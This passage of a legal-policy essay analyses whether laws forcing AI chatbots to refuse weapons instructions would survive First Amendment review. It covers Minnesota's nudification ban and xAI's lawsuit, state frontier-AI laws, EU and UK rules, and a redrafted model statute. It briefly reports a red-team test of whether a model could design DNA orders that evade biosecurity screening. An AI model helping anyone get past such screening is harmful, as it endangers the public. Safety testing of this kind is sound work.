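Open-weight models create a bigger gap. A statute could forbid American companies to publish dangerous ones, but it could not recall copies already downloaded or easily bind foreign developers. If a downloadable model gives the same help, refusals by public chatbots stop only the people who do not switch to it. The state could reply that many attackers are amateurs who will give up at a small obstacle. That is plausible, since the novices in both biology studies struggled to get the best out of the models. But no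 trial described here measured how many people stop looking after a refusal, and under *Brown*, the state would have to prove that many do.

Controls on materials are the most obvious less restrictive alternative. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A rule requiring this would regulate sales and leave students and novelists free to ask an AI system anything. Federal law similarly requires a licence or permit to obtain commercial explosives.

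The state would have to prove that such controls are not enough. It has a reasonable case for biology, because some routes to a weapon do not involve ordering DNA and screening is imperfect. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA orders that would pass screening and still assemble into a virus. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and the company doubts that the test predicts real success. The result is weak evidence that AI can defeat screening, but it gives governments a reason to keep testing. For explosives, the state can point out that people improvise bombs from ordinary goods that no permit covers.

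The state would find it harder to reject an alternative safeguard that depends on the user. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. Such flags will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker who reveals nothing will not trigger one. But with this safeguard, a chatbot can stop answering a user who has announced an attack and still answer a student. To justify requiring the chatbot to refuse both, the state would need evidence that a general refusal would stop a significant number of attackers whom the targeted one misses.

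## Laws that already require AI safeguards

In 2026 Minnesota made companies liable if people can use their tools to "nudify" someone, which means making a realistic fake nude image of a real person. The law is built much like the imagined statute, but it covers pictures instead of instructions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing to overturn it, and a federal appeals court is considering the case. California, New York and the European Union mostly regulate how companies manage risk. Their laws raise fewer free-speech problems but leave more of the decisions about refusals to the companies.

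### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify an image or video with it, or nudifying one on a user's behalf. An image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original did not, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The law exempts tools that require the user to have substantial technical or artistic skill, which protects ordinary photo-editing software.

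The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A person shown in an image can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. Only one legislator voted against the bill. Three women had testified that a man they trusted had nudified photographs of them and dozens of others.

A company can violate Minnesota's AI nudification ban without intent or knowledge. The law has no exception for people who consent to an image of themselves, and no defence for a company that tried in good faith to block such images. In the MPR News interview *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), law professor Jeff Kosseff called this "basically strict liability". New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5090, by contrast, would excuse a company that made reasonable efforts.

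Laws on sexual deepfakes typically penalise the people who make the images rather than the makers of the tools (Fortune, 2026). The federal Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, also requires websites and apps to have a process for removing the images.

### *xAI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. The definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being", according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, so xAI says it could cover pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. One of the company's examples is a satirical image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objected that it could owe penalties even though it bans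 nudification and enforces the ban.

Two days later xAI asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law (Frank, 2026, *Order*).

The U.S. Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge but took no side on whether to grant a preliminary injunction, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. xAI had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right, and he again held its delay against it. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that he also considered changes xAI had already made in Minnesota to Grok, its chatbot and image generator. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest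 tipped "steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

The September ruling did not approve strict liability for AI companies. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a record of the case, notes that Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. He wrote that the constitutional issues "deserve, and will receive, full consideration", and expected to address them when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss, which is on hold.

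xAI appealed the same day. Frank declined to block the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, disagreed and put the law on hold on 2 October (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

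Judges usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so the panel may have had doubts about the law, or it may only have been more forgiving about the delay. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, suggests that the appeal could settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable. But the court could rule on irreparable harm alone and leave that question to Frank.

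### Is an image generator a tool?

Minnesota mainly argues that its nudification law regulates a tool, not speech. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office compares a nudification tool to a lock pick, which a thief might use to break into a bookshop but has nothing to do with reading. The office adds that people can still make the same picture in other ways, since a satirist can use Photoshop and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one.

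The argument has two weaknesses. The brief cites the Third Circuit's ruling on printable guns as a decision that gun code is not expressive, but the court held only that Defense Distributed's complaint had not shown that the code was expressive. The larger weakness is that Minnesota's law applies only if the finished picture shows certain parts of the body, and a ban that depends on what a picture shows looks content-based. The Supreme Court held in *Chiles* that a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny by calling speech something else.

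The state also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and cannot rely on its users' rights. It says xAI's interests conflict with its users' because xAI forbids them to nudify real people and has sued at least one user accused of doing so. A state defending a refusal mandate could try the same argument against a company that already refuses weapons requests. The argument would work only for requests the company itself wants to refuse, because a company that wants to answer the chemistry student shares her interest.

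Minnesota has a stronger argument that much of what the law covers has no constitutional protection. Sexual images of real children and obscene images are unprotected. The brief puts images shared without consent in the same group, citing *State v. Casillas* (2020), but in that case the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to create a new unprotected category. It upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images under strict scrutiny, partly because the ban required fault and a lack of consent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* complains that legislators ignored the "clear roadmap" the court had given them.

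### The bookseller who had not read the book

xAI's best precedent on strict liability is *Smith v. California*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction in 1959. A Los Angeles court had sentenced Eleazer Smith, 72, to 30 days in jail in 1956 for selling *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel that the authorities considered obscene. He had never read it, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Smith v. California*. The city's ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, and the Court wrote that its definition of the crime "included no element of scienter", or guilty knowledge. *Obscenity Law Imposing Strict Liability Declared Unconstitutional*, a law review note, explains that the Court reversed the conviction solely because the ordinance didn't require such knowledge.

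Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who can go to jail for a book he has not read will stock only the books he has read. Nobody can read everything in a shop, so the public would lose many lawful books along with the obscene ones. Brennan accepted that a state may hold a grocer strictly liable for contaminated food, but an overcautious grocer does not deprive anyone of speech.

The Court did not say how much fault a conviction requires. It left open whether an honest mistake about a book's obscenity would excuse the seller, and whether a state might sometimes require him to investigate further. *Smith* rules out liability without fault, at least in criminal cases, but does not clearly rule out liability for carelessness.

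The Eighth Circuit has extended the knowledge requirement beyond obscenity. In *Video Software Dealers Ass'n v. Webster* (1992), it struck down a Missouri law against renting or selling violent videos to minors, partly because the law did not require knowledge. The court said any law that chills protected speech must include that requirement. The judges hearing xAI's appeal must follow this precedent unless they can distinguish it.

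Minnesota could try to distinguish both cases. Its law imposes civil penalties, while Smith faced jail. That difference may not matter much, because the court in *Herceg* recognised that damages can silence a publisher just as effectively, and $500,000 for each use is a heavy penalty. The state could also argue that xAI is more like the book's author than the bookseller, because xAI built the image generator and can test and change it, while Smith could only read the book or decline to sell it.

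Minnesota answers the strict-liability objection in its brief mainly by citing xAI's own figures. In 2026 the company had suspended about 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. Minnesota says a company that can count the abuse cannot "play the proverbial ostrich". The figures show that xAI knows some users abuse its tool, but the law would also penalise a company that had no such knowledge. They also show that xAI detects a good deal of abuse, and the state would have less evidence to cite against a company that detected none.

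### What carries over to weapons instructions

*Smith* would help a company fighting a refusal mandate, because the Court's reasoning did not depend on whether the novel was protected. The Court assumed that a state could ban obscene books but still required knowledge by the bookseller. Even if a state established that explosives instructions are unprotected when given to a user who has announced an attack, *Smith* suggests that it would still need to show some fault by the company before penalising the answer.

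An AI company is worse off than Smith in one respect. A bookseller with a small shop could have avoided liability by reading every book, but a chatbot company has no sure way to avoid it because even the best filters miss some dangerous requests.

Several of Minnesota's other arguments depend on how nudified images cause harm. The state says a woman loses her dignity and privacy as soon as the tool produces the picture, even if the user never shares it, whereas weapons instructions injure nobody unless a reader acts on them. Minnesota can also count the harmful images. Legislators were given one estimate that an AI tool on a prominent social media site had produced about 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. A state regulating weapons instructions would instead have to prove uplift, meaning that the instructions made users more able to cause harm.

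Companies can also separate harmful from harmless output more easily with nudified images than with instructions for explosives. xAI has acknowledged that it can disable Grok's nudification ability selectively, and users can still edit family photographs and make colouring pages. But a model's ability to explain explosives is part of its ability to explain chemistry. A filter can usually detect a naked person in a picture, while a question about explosives may look the same whether a student or an attacker asks it.

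Minnesota's argument about alternatives would be awkward for a state defending a refusal mandate. If the state told the novelist that she could find her details in a library, she could reply that an attacker could find them there too. The argument makes more sense for nudification, because the alternatives to an automatic tool require skill or the cooperation of the person pictured.

If the Eighth Circuit strikes down Minnesota's nudification law for lack of a fault requirement, the same reasoning should apply even more strongly to a law requiring AI systems to refuse weapons instructions, because answers to dangerous chemistry questions have more lawful uses than fake nude pictures of real people. If the court upholds the Minnesota law because nudification harms its victim immediately and has few lawful uses, the decision would be much less help to a state defending a refusal requirement.

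### California and New York regulate the process

California nearly adopted a broader duty in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

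SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, and a developer whose model readily explained how to make a biological weapon would have had difficulty showing that it had done so. The bill was therefore a partial refusal mandate with a negligence standard, though it did not require a model to refuse any particular question. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so it would not have covered most questions about explosives.

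A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the ban with duties much like California's and cut the penalties. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

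| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
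| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who report dangers. Like SB 1047, the law does not cover information that is publicly available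 elsewhere in much the same form.

California does not tell companies what their AI models must refuse, but a company that promises in its framework to block help with biological weapons can face a penalty if it breaks that promise. The state can therefore enforce some refusals, although the company chooses them and can change them by publishing a revised framework with its reasons. The disadvantage is that a careful company takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

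A duty to publish still raises a First Amendment question, because the government is compelling a company to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A framework on biological weapons covers more factual matters, such as what a company tests and what it does with the results.

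Another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what data they trained their models on, has fared better so far. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it because xAI had not shown that its challenge was likely to succeed, PPC Land reported. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the state used the language of intermediate scrutiny, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A ruling would show how the court treats compelled disclosure by AI companies, but it would not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because this law concerns training data.

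Federal law could also pre-empt, or displace, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Neither an executive order nor the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 can repeal a state law. The task force needs a legal ground, such as a conflict with a federal statute or the First Amendment. xAI alleges a First Amendment conflict in Minnesota.

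### Europe

The European Union requires more of developers than California does. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to open-weight models too. The Act gave the European Commission power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

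A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. Every signatory must assess the risk that its models could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, restricting access, and training a model to refuse certain requests. European law requires developers to reduce this risk, but they can use safeguards other than refusal if those work well enough.

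The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online covers instructions for making explosives or other weapons for terrorist purposes. A national authority can order a hosting service to remove them within an hour. Material published for education, journalism, art or research is exempt. The regulation applies to services that store user content and make it available to the public, so it would cover a chatbot's instructions that someone posted on a forum, but probably not the private conversation in which the chatbot wrote them.

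British law can punish the person who receives the information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. The prosecution does not have to prove that the person planned an attack. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed the offence in 2009 by holding that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, so a train timetable does not count even if a terrorist would find it useful.

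A general explanation of unstable compounds should also fall outside section 58. The novelist who persuades a chatbot to write working instructions is at greater legal risk, because she may then possess a prohibited record. A reasonable excuse is a defence, but the Act expressly mentions journalism and academic research, not fiction, so she would have to convince a court that writing her novel was a reasonable excuse. In the United States, she would not violate section 842(p) by reading the same text.

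Britain can have such an offence because European free-speech law does not presume that a law is invalid when it singles out a subject. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but it lets governments restrict that freedom by a clear law if the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as national security or preventing crime. Courts ask whether the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to it, and they allow national governments some latitude.

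The European Court of Human Rights still objects to rules that block much more than they need to. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website that it considered insulting to the country's founder, but its order blocked all of Google Sites, including the applicant's academic pages. The human rights court found a violation of Article 10 and criticised the Turkish courts for not considering a narrower measure or the effect on other users. The chemistry student could rely on that reasoning against a general ban on answering questions about explosives. A ban limited to detailed help with biological weapons would be much easier to defend.

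## Writing a safeguard law that is lawful and works

An American legislature that wanted a narrow law on dangerous answers would have to decide which weapons to cover and whether to regulate the answers, the company's precautions, users' access or physical materials. The constitutional test depends on which of these it regulates. The table compares eight options. Its last column is a judgement based on the evidence about uplift and refusals, because no trial has compared the options directly.

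| Option | Likely test | Strongest objection | Reply | Danger reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on listed subjects | Strict scrutiny | It blocks students and novelists along with attackers | A narrower rule misses attackers who hide their plans | Little for explosives, perhaps much more for biological weapons |
| Liability for knowingly helping an identified wrongdoer | Rational basis, if a court follows *Arthur* | The First Amendment may require intent | Knowing help is useful to an attacker whatever the helper wants | Small, because many attackers reveal nothing |
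| Strict liability for outputs | Strict scrutiny, and *Smith* requires some fault | Companies will refuse every borderline request | A company can test and change its model | Uncertain, with many more wrongful refusals |
| Reasonable safeguards once tests show a dangerous capability | Probably strict scrutiny if the safeguards must block answers | The capability is an ability to explain things | The duty covers only grave dangers, and the company chooses the method | Potentially the most for biology, but only on models a company hosts |
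| Testing and disclosure | Intermediate scrutiny for facts, strict for opinions | The state is forcing companies to speak | Customers need facts about the product | Indirect |
| Verified access for professionals | Strict scrutiny, unless a court extends *Paxton* | Students and novelists have no credentials | Some lawful users get answers that a ban would deny them | Moderate, though a malicious insider could pass the check |
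| Conditions on government purchasing | Lenient, if they concern only what the government buys | Officials could use contracts to control what the public hears | The company can sell the public a different version | Small, unless companies give every customer the same safeguards |
| Controls on materials and equipment | Rational basis | People can improvise or buy elsewhere | The controls work wherever the instructions came from | Substantial for some biological weapons, limited for homemade bombs |

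Whether a purchasing condition is lawful depends on how far it reaches beyond what the government is buying. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program it funds. An agency could therefore require that its staff's chatbot refuse weapons questions. It would have a much weaker legal case for buying only from companies whose public chatbots also refuse them.

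Verified access is easier to defend as an exception to a restriction than as a general rule. If everyone had to prove their profession before asking about explosives, a chemistry student would lose an answer she can get today. But if a law already bars AI systems from giving detailed help with biological weapons, exempting vetted scientists reduces the burden on lawful speech.

### Whether a capability threshold is neutral

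A duty that begins when tests show a dangerous capability seems to avoid naming forbidden subjects. Suppose a law covers only models that, without safeguards, make people with basic training much more likely to complete a step towards a biological weapon. The state could argue that it regulates what a model can do, as it might regulate an engine's power.

The comparison fails because the model makes people more likely to succeed by giving them information. A tester has to examine what the answers enable people to do, and the company can meet its duty only by changing or withholding answers. In 1986 the Supreme Court treated a zoning rule for adult cinemas as content-neutral because the city was concerned about crime and property values near the cinemas, not about the films. A state cannot easily make that argument about weapons instructions, because the danger comes from users learning and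 applying the information in an answer.

Mark and Scher try to separate safety from censorship with the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They consider a rule against producing bioweapon instructions closer to a ban on conduct. The weapons rule is viewpoint-neutral because it takes no side in a debate, whereas DeepSeek's refusals suppress criticism of a government. But the rule is not content-neutral, and since *Chiles* a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny by calling speech conduct.

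Mark and Scher think a restriction on the instructions could survive strict scrutiny. They point to *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign donations and said that a law need not be "perfectly tailored". They also suggest modelling the tests on frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic already use to decide which capabilities are dangerous. That would help a state show that its law targets the gravest risks, although a company's voluntary standard does not prove that a compulsory one is necessary.

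Whether the law is content-based depends more on the duty that follows the test than on the threshold. A dangerous result might require the company only to guard its model against theft, which restricts no answers. But if the company must withhold explanations, the law is probably content-based, however neutrally the legislature describes the trigger. The threshold still helps with tailoring, because it exempts models that add nothing to what people can already find.

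### Making companies publish test results

A law that requires testing needs a way for officials and the public to learn the results, but ordering a company to publish them compels speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech because the government is deciding what someone says. They are more lenient with commercial speech, mainly advertising and other speech about a sale. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes two milder tests for commercial speech.

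The first test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), is a form of intermediate scrutiny. The law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The second comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosure if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test.

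*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder to use. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that scientific disputes count as controversy too. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about mobile phone radiation, but courts later rejected mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

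A required label saying that a chatbot "can help people make biological weapons" would face the same objection, because the laboratory evidence is inconclusive. A company could publish a trial's results, including the margin of error, without taking a side on whether chatbots provide such help.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) blocked California's reporting rule for social media companies. The judges held that the reports were not commercial speech, although California called the rule a transparency measure, because they would reveal a company's opinions on politically contested subjects. It made little difference that a company had to report only policies it already had. The court gave the example of a law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations, which would not be commercial speech even though some customers would want to know them.

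The court did not decide whether California could require companies to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. It suggested a narrower rule, under which a company would disclose whether it moderates a category of speech without having to define the category, but it did not say that this rule would be lawful.

The same court drew a clearer distinction on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. One requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and later those of their suppliers and customers. The other requires reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to the company. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that a divided panel treated figures about a company's own emissions as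 commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and let that requirement stand. It applied strict scrutiny to the requirements covering supplier and customer emissions and climate-related financial risks, and found both probably unconstitutional.

The court objected to the disclosure of suppliers' emissions because they concerned other people's conduct. It objected to the risk reports because, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), they required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and value judgements about how a business should respond. The ruling is preliminary, and either side could still seek further review.

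Applied to AI, *Sanchez* suggests that a state may require a company to publish which tests it ran, how the model scored, and how often its filters missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones. These are facts about the company's own product. Requiring an opinion on how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe would be legally riskier, because that opinion predicts what strangers will do. A developer of an open-weight model could also object to reporting what people do with downloaded copies, which it controls no more than a company controls its suppliers' emissions. By this reasoning, the parts of SB 53 that require risk assessments are more vulnerable than those that require descriptions of tests, although biological weapons are a less partisan subject than climate policy.

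A state needs evidence to justify a reporting requirement, even one limited to facts. In *Sanchez* the court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report them. It rejected California's separate claim that the law prevented misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. A state defending a requirement to report AI test results could rely on customers' interest in comparing products, but it would need its own evidence to claim that the reports reduce misuse.

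The main AI case on disclosure is xAI's challenge to California's law on training data. Judge Jesus Bernal, who refused to block the law, found that it probably regulates commercial speech because, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, it helps the public decide whether to use a model. He chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the law had little to do with misleading advertisements. He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief supporting such laws, which argues that they help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The argument about consumers fits the case law on commercial speech, while the argument about citizens comes closer to the reasoning that failed in *X Corp.* The appeal was still undecided on 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force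 AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. That advice fits *Sanchez*, which came five months later. It also suggests a weakness in rules about models that a company uses only internally, because a court might doubt that reports about models nobody is buying are commercial speech.

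### Licensing proposals

Some writers would go further and require a licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposed rules for the data centre, the training of a model and its release. Microsoft, for example, might need a licence for the data centre where OpenAI trains a model, and OpenAI might need one licence to train the model and another to release it. The conditions could include security against theft, regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release.

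Smith did not discuss the First Amendment, but his three stages raise different problems under it. A rule on locks and passwords at a data centre does not restrict speech, so the objection to prior restraints applies mainly to the licence for release.

Mark and Scher think licensing could be lawful with the proper procedures, and they take aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models. They argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because existing statutes probably give agencies too little authority, and they worry that agency procedures are too slow for AI. Smith thought speed might be the most important quality in a licensing body. A slow agency would fail constitutionally as well as practically, because indefinite delay can suppress speech as effectively as a refusal.

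The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a more limited power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosures, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. This would be a clear improvement on Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, which came with no public standard or prompt hearing. But a temporary order would still stop people from receiving answers before a court had ruled, so the government would need strong evidence of an urgent danger. These proposals are early work, and the publisher of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* calls that paper a starting point.

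### The statute rewritten

The imagined statute orders every general-purpose chatbot to refuse instructions for making explosives or biological weapons. It has no exceptions and requires no fault. A version with a better chance in court might read as follows:

1. **Harm.** Clauses 2 to 4 apply to biological weapons capable of killing 10,000 or more people in one incident.
2. **Meaningful assistance.** This means specific, usable help that makes a person with basic scientific training materially more likely to make or release such a weapon than the same person using public sources. It does not include general scientific knowledge.
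3. **Duty.** A developer must test each new frontier model. If the tests show that the model gives meaningful assistance without safeguards, the developer must take reasonable measures to withhold that assistance from the public. The developer chooses the measures and does not need approval to release the model.
4. **Fault.** A court may impose a civil penalty only if the state proves that the developer knew of the danger and recklessly failed to take reasonable measures.
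5. **Known attackers.** A company may not give instructions for making explosives or biological weapons to a user it knows is planning a violent crime.
6. **Protected uses.** Clauses 2 to 4 do not restrict education, journalism, fiction or research that contains no meaningful assistance. Vetted researchers, and students they supervise, may receive fuller answers.
7. **Safe harbour.** A developer is not liable under clause 4 for an individual answer if it tested the model, used safeguards that independent tests found effective, and promptly fixed failures it knew about.
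8. **Appeal.** A developer that refuses a request because of this law must tell the user so. The user may ask for a human review and then for a prompt ruling from the responsible agency. If the user disputes the ruling, the agency must prove to a court that the law requires refusal.
9. **Disclosure.** Developers must publish the tests they ran, a summary of the results and the safeguards they use. They must give hazardous details only to the agency.
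10. **Review.** The law expires after two years unless the legislature renews it in light of new independent trials. If a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force.

The figure in clause 1 roughly follows Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would be easier for a state to meet. But a large conventional bomb could exceed it, and the state has no measured uplift to justify a general restriction on explosives. Any precise figure is somewhat arbitrary, and experts estimating what a weapon could do might disagree by a factor of ten.

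### Comparing a model with public sources

In clause 2, a court would ask what "public sources" includes. If the term covers only books and websites, the law might require a company to withhold help that anyone could get from a downloadable model, which would restrict speech without reducing the danger much. The better reading includes any model that the public can readily obtain. The duty would then shrink each time someone released a more capable open-weight model. That is awkward for the state, but it matches what refusals by hosted chatbots can achieve.

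The clause must also give companies fair notice. A detailed public list of forbidden information would help attackers, while a secret list would leave users not knowing what the law restricts. The agency could publish the general categories with harmless examples and give developers the hazardous details in confidence. A developer should not face a penalty for withholding too little until it has received those details.

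The state also cannot rely entirely on laboratory trials for the tests in clause 3. Newer models appeared before the randomised trial with novices ended, and its inconclusive result would not have triggered the duty. A drafter could accept quicker evidence, such as expert grading of attack plans, but those grades are predictions. A grave enough danger may justify acting on them; in *Holder*, judges deferred to predictions about terrorism. The two-year limit at least forces the legislature to check whether the predictions were right.

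### Choosing the level of fault

Recklessness is a compromise between the intent that Judge Gregory thought necessary in *Arthur* and the strict liability in Minnesota's nudification law. The Supreme Court accepted recklessness for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), requiring proof that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as threatening violence. Neither *Counterman* nor *Smith* decides what a state must prove against an AI company. *Counterman* also concerned true threats, which are already unprotected, whereas weapons information has lawful uses.

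A negligence standard would reach companies that carelessly overlooked a danger, but it would also expose a careful company to a jury's judgement after an attack. Clause 4 instead bases liability on what the company did with results it already had. Clause 3 requires testing so that a company cannot avoid liability by never looking for dangers.

Clause 5 uses a knowledge standard because it closely follows section 842(p). It adds little to federal law except a civil remedy and coverage of violent crimes under state law. The drafter should define "knows" to include what an employee has read and facts the company has deliberately avoided confirming. A filter warning that no employee has read should not automatically count as knowledge, because many flagged users are innocent. A state could also count warnings that the company treats as certain enough to suspend an account, although companies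 might respond by weakening their suspension rules.

### Protecting lawful users without ordering an answer

Clause 6 depends mainly on what an answer contains. A chatbot could describe a laboratory accident, explain the history of a weapons programme or write a tense scene about an outbreak, as long as it left out details that would help someone make a weapon. An exemption for anyone who claims to be a novelist would be useless, because an attacker could make the same claim. An exemption only for established writers and news organisations would favour some speakers over others.

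Over-refusal is harder to prevent. Requiring companies to answer the chemistry student, or limiting how many harmless requests they refuse, would compel speech, and a company's refusals may have stronger protection than its answers. The safe harbour therefore does not limit refusals, and clause 8 does not require a company to answer. A successful appeal only establishes that the statute does not require the refusal, so the company could still decline for its own reasons.

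An agency hearing appeals could not review thousands of conversations individually, so it should rule on types of question and publish the rulings where that is safe. Users should be able to appeal without giving their names unless they want the fuller access that clause 6 offers to vetted researchers. *Freedman* supports putting the burden on the agency and setting a short deadline, even though the case concerned film licensing rather than penalties after publication.

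The last sentence of clause 10 addresses a problem that arose in both *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*. In each case the Ninth Circuit found part of a disclosure law probably invalid and sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether the rest could remain in force. California courts normally keep the valid parts when a statute provides that they should stand alone.

### The four users under both versions

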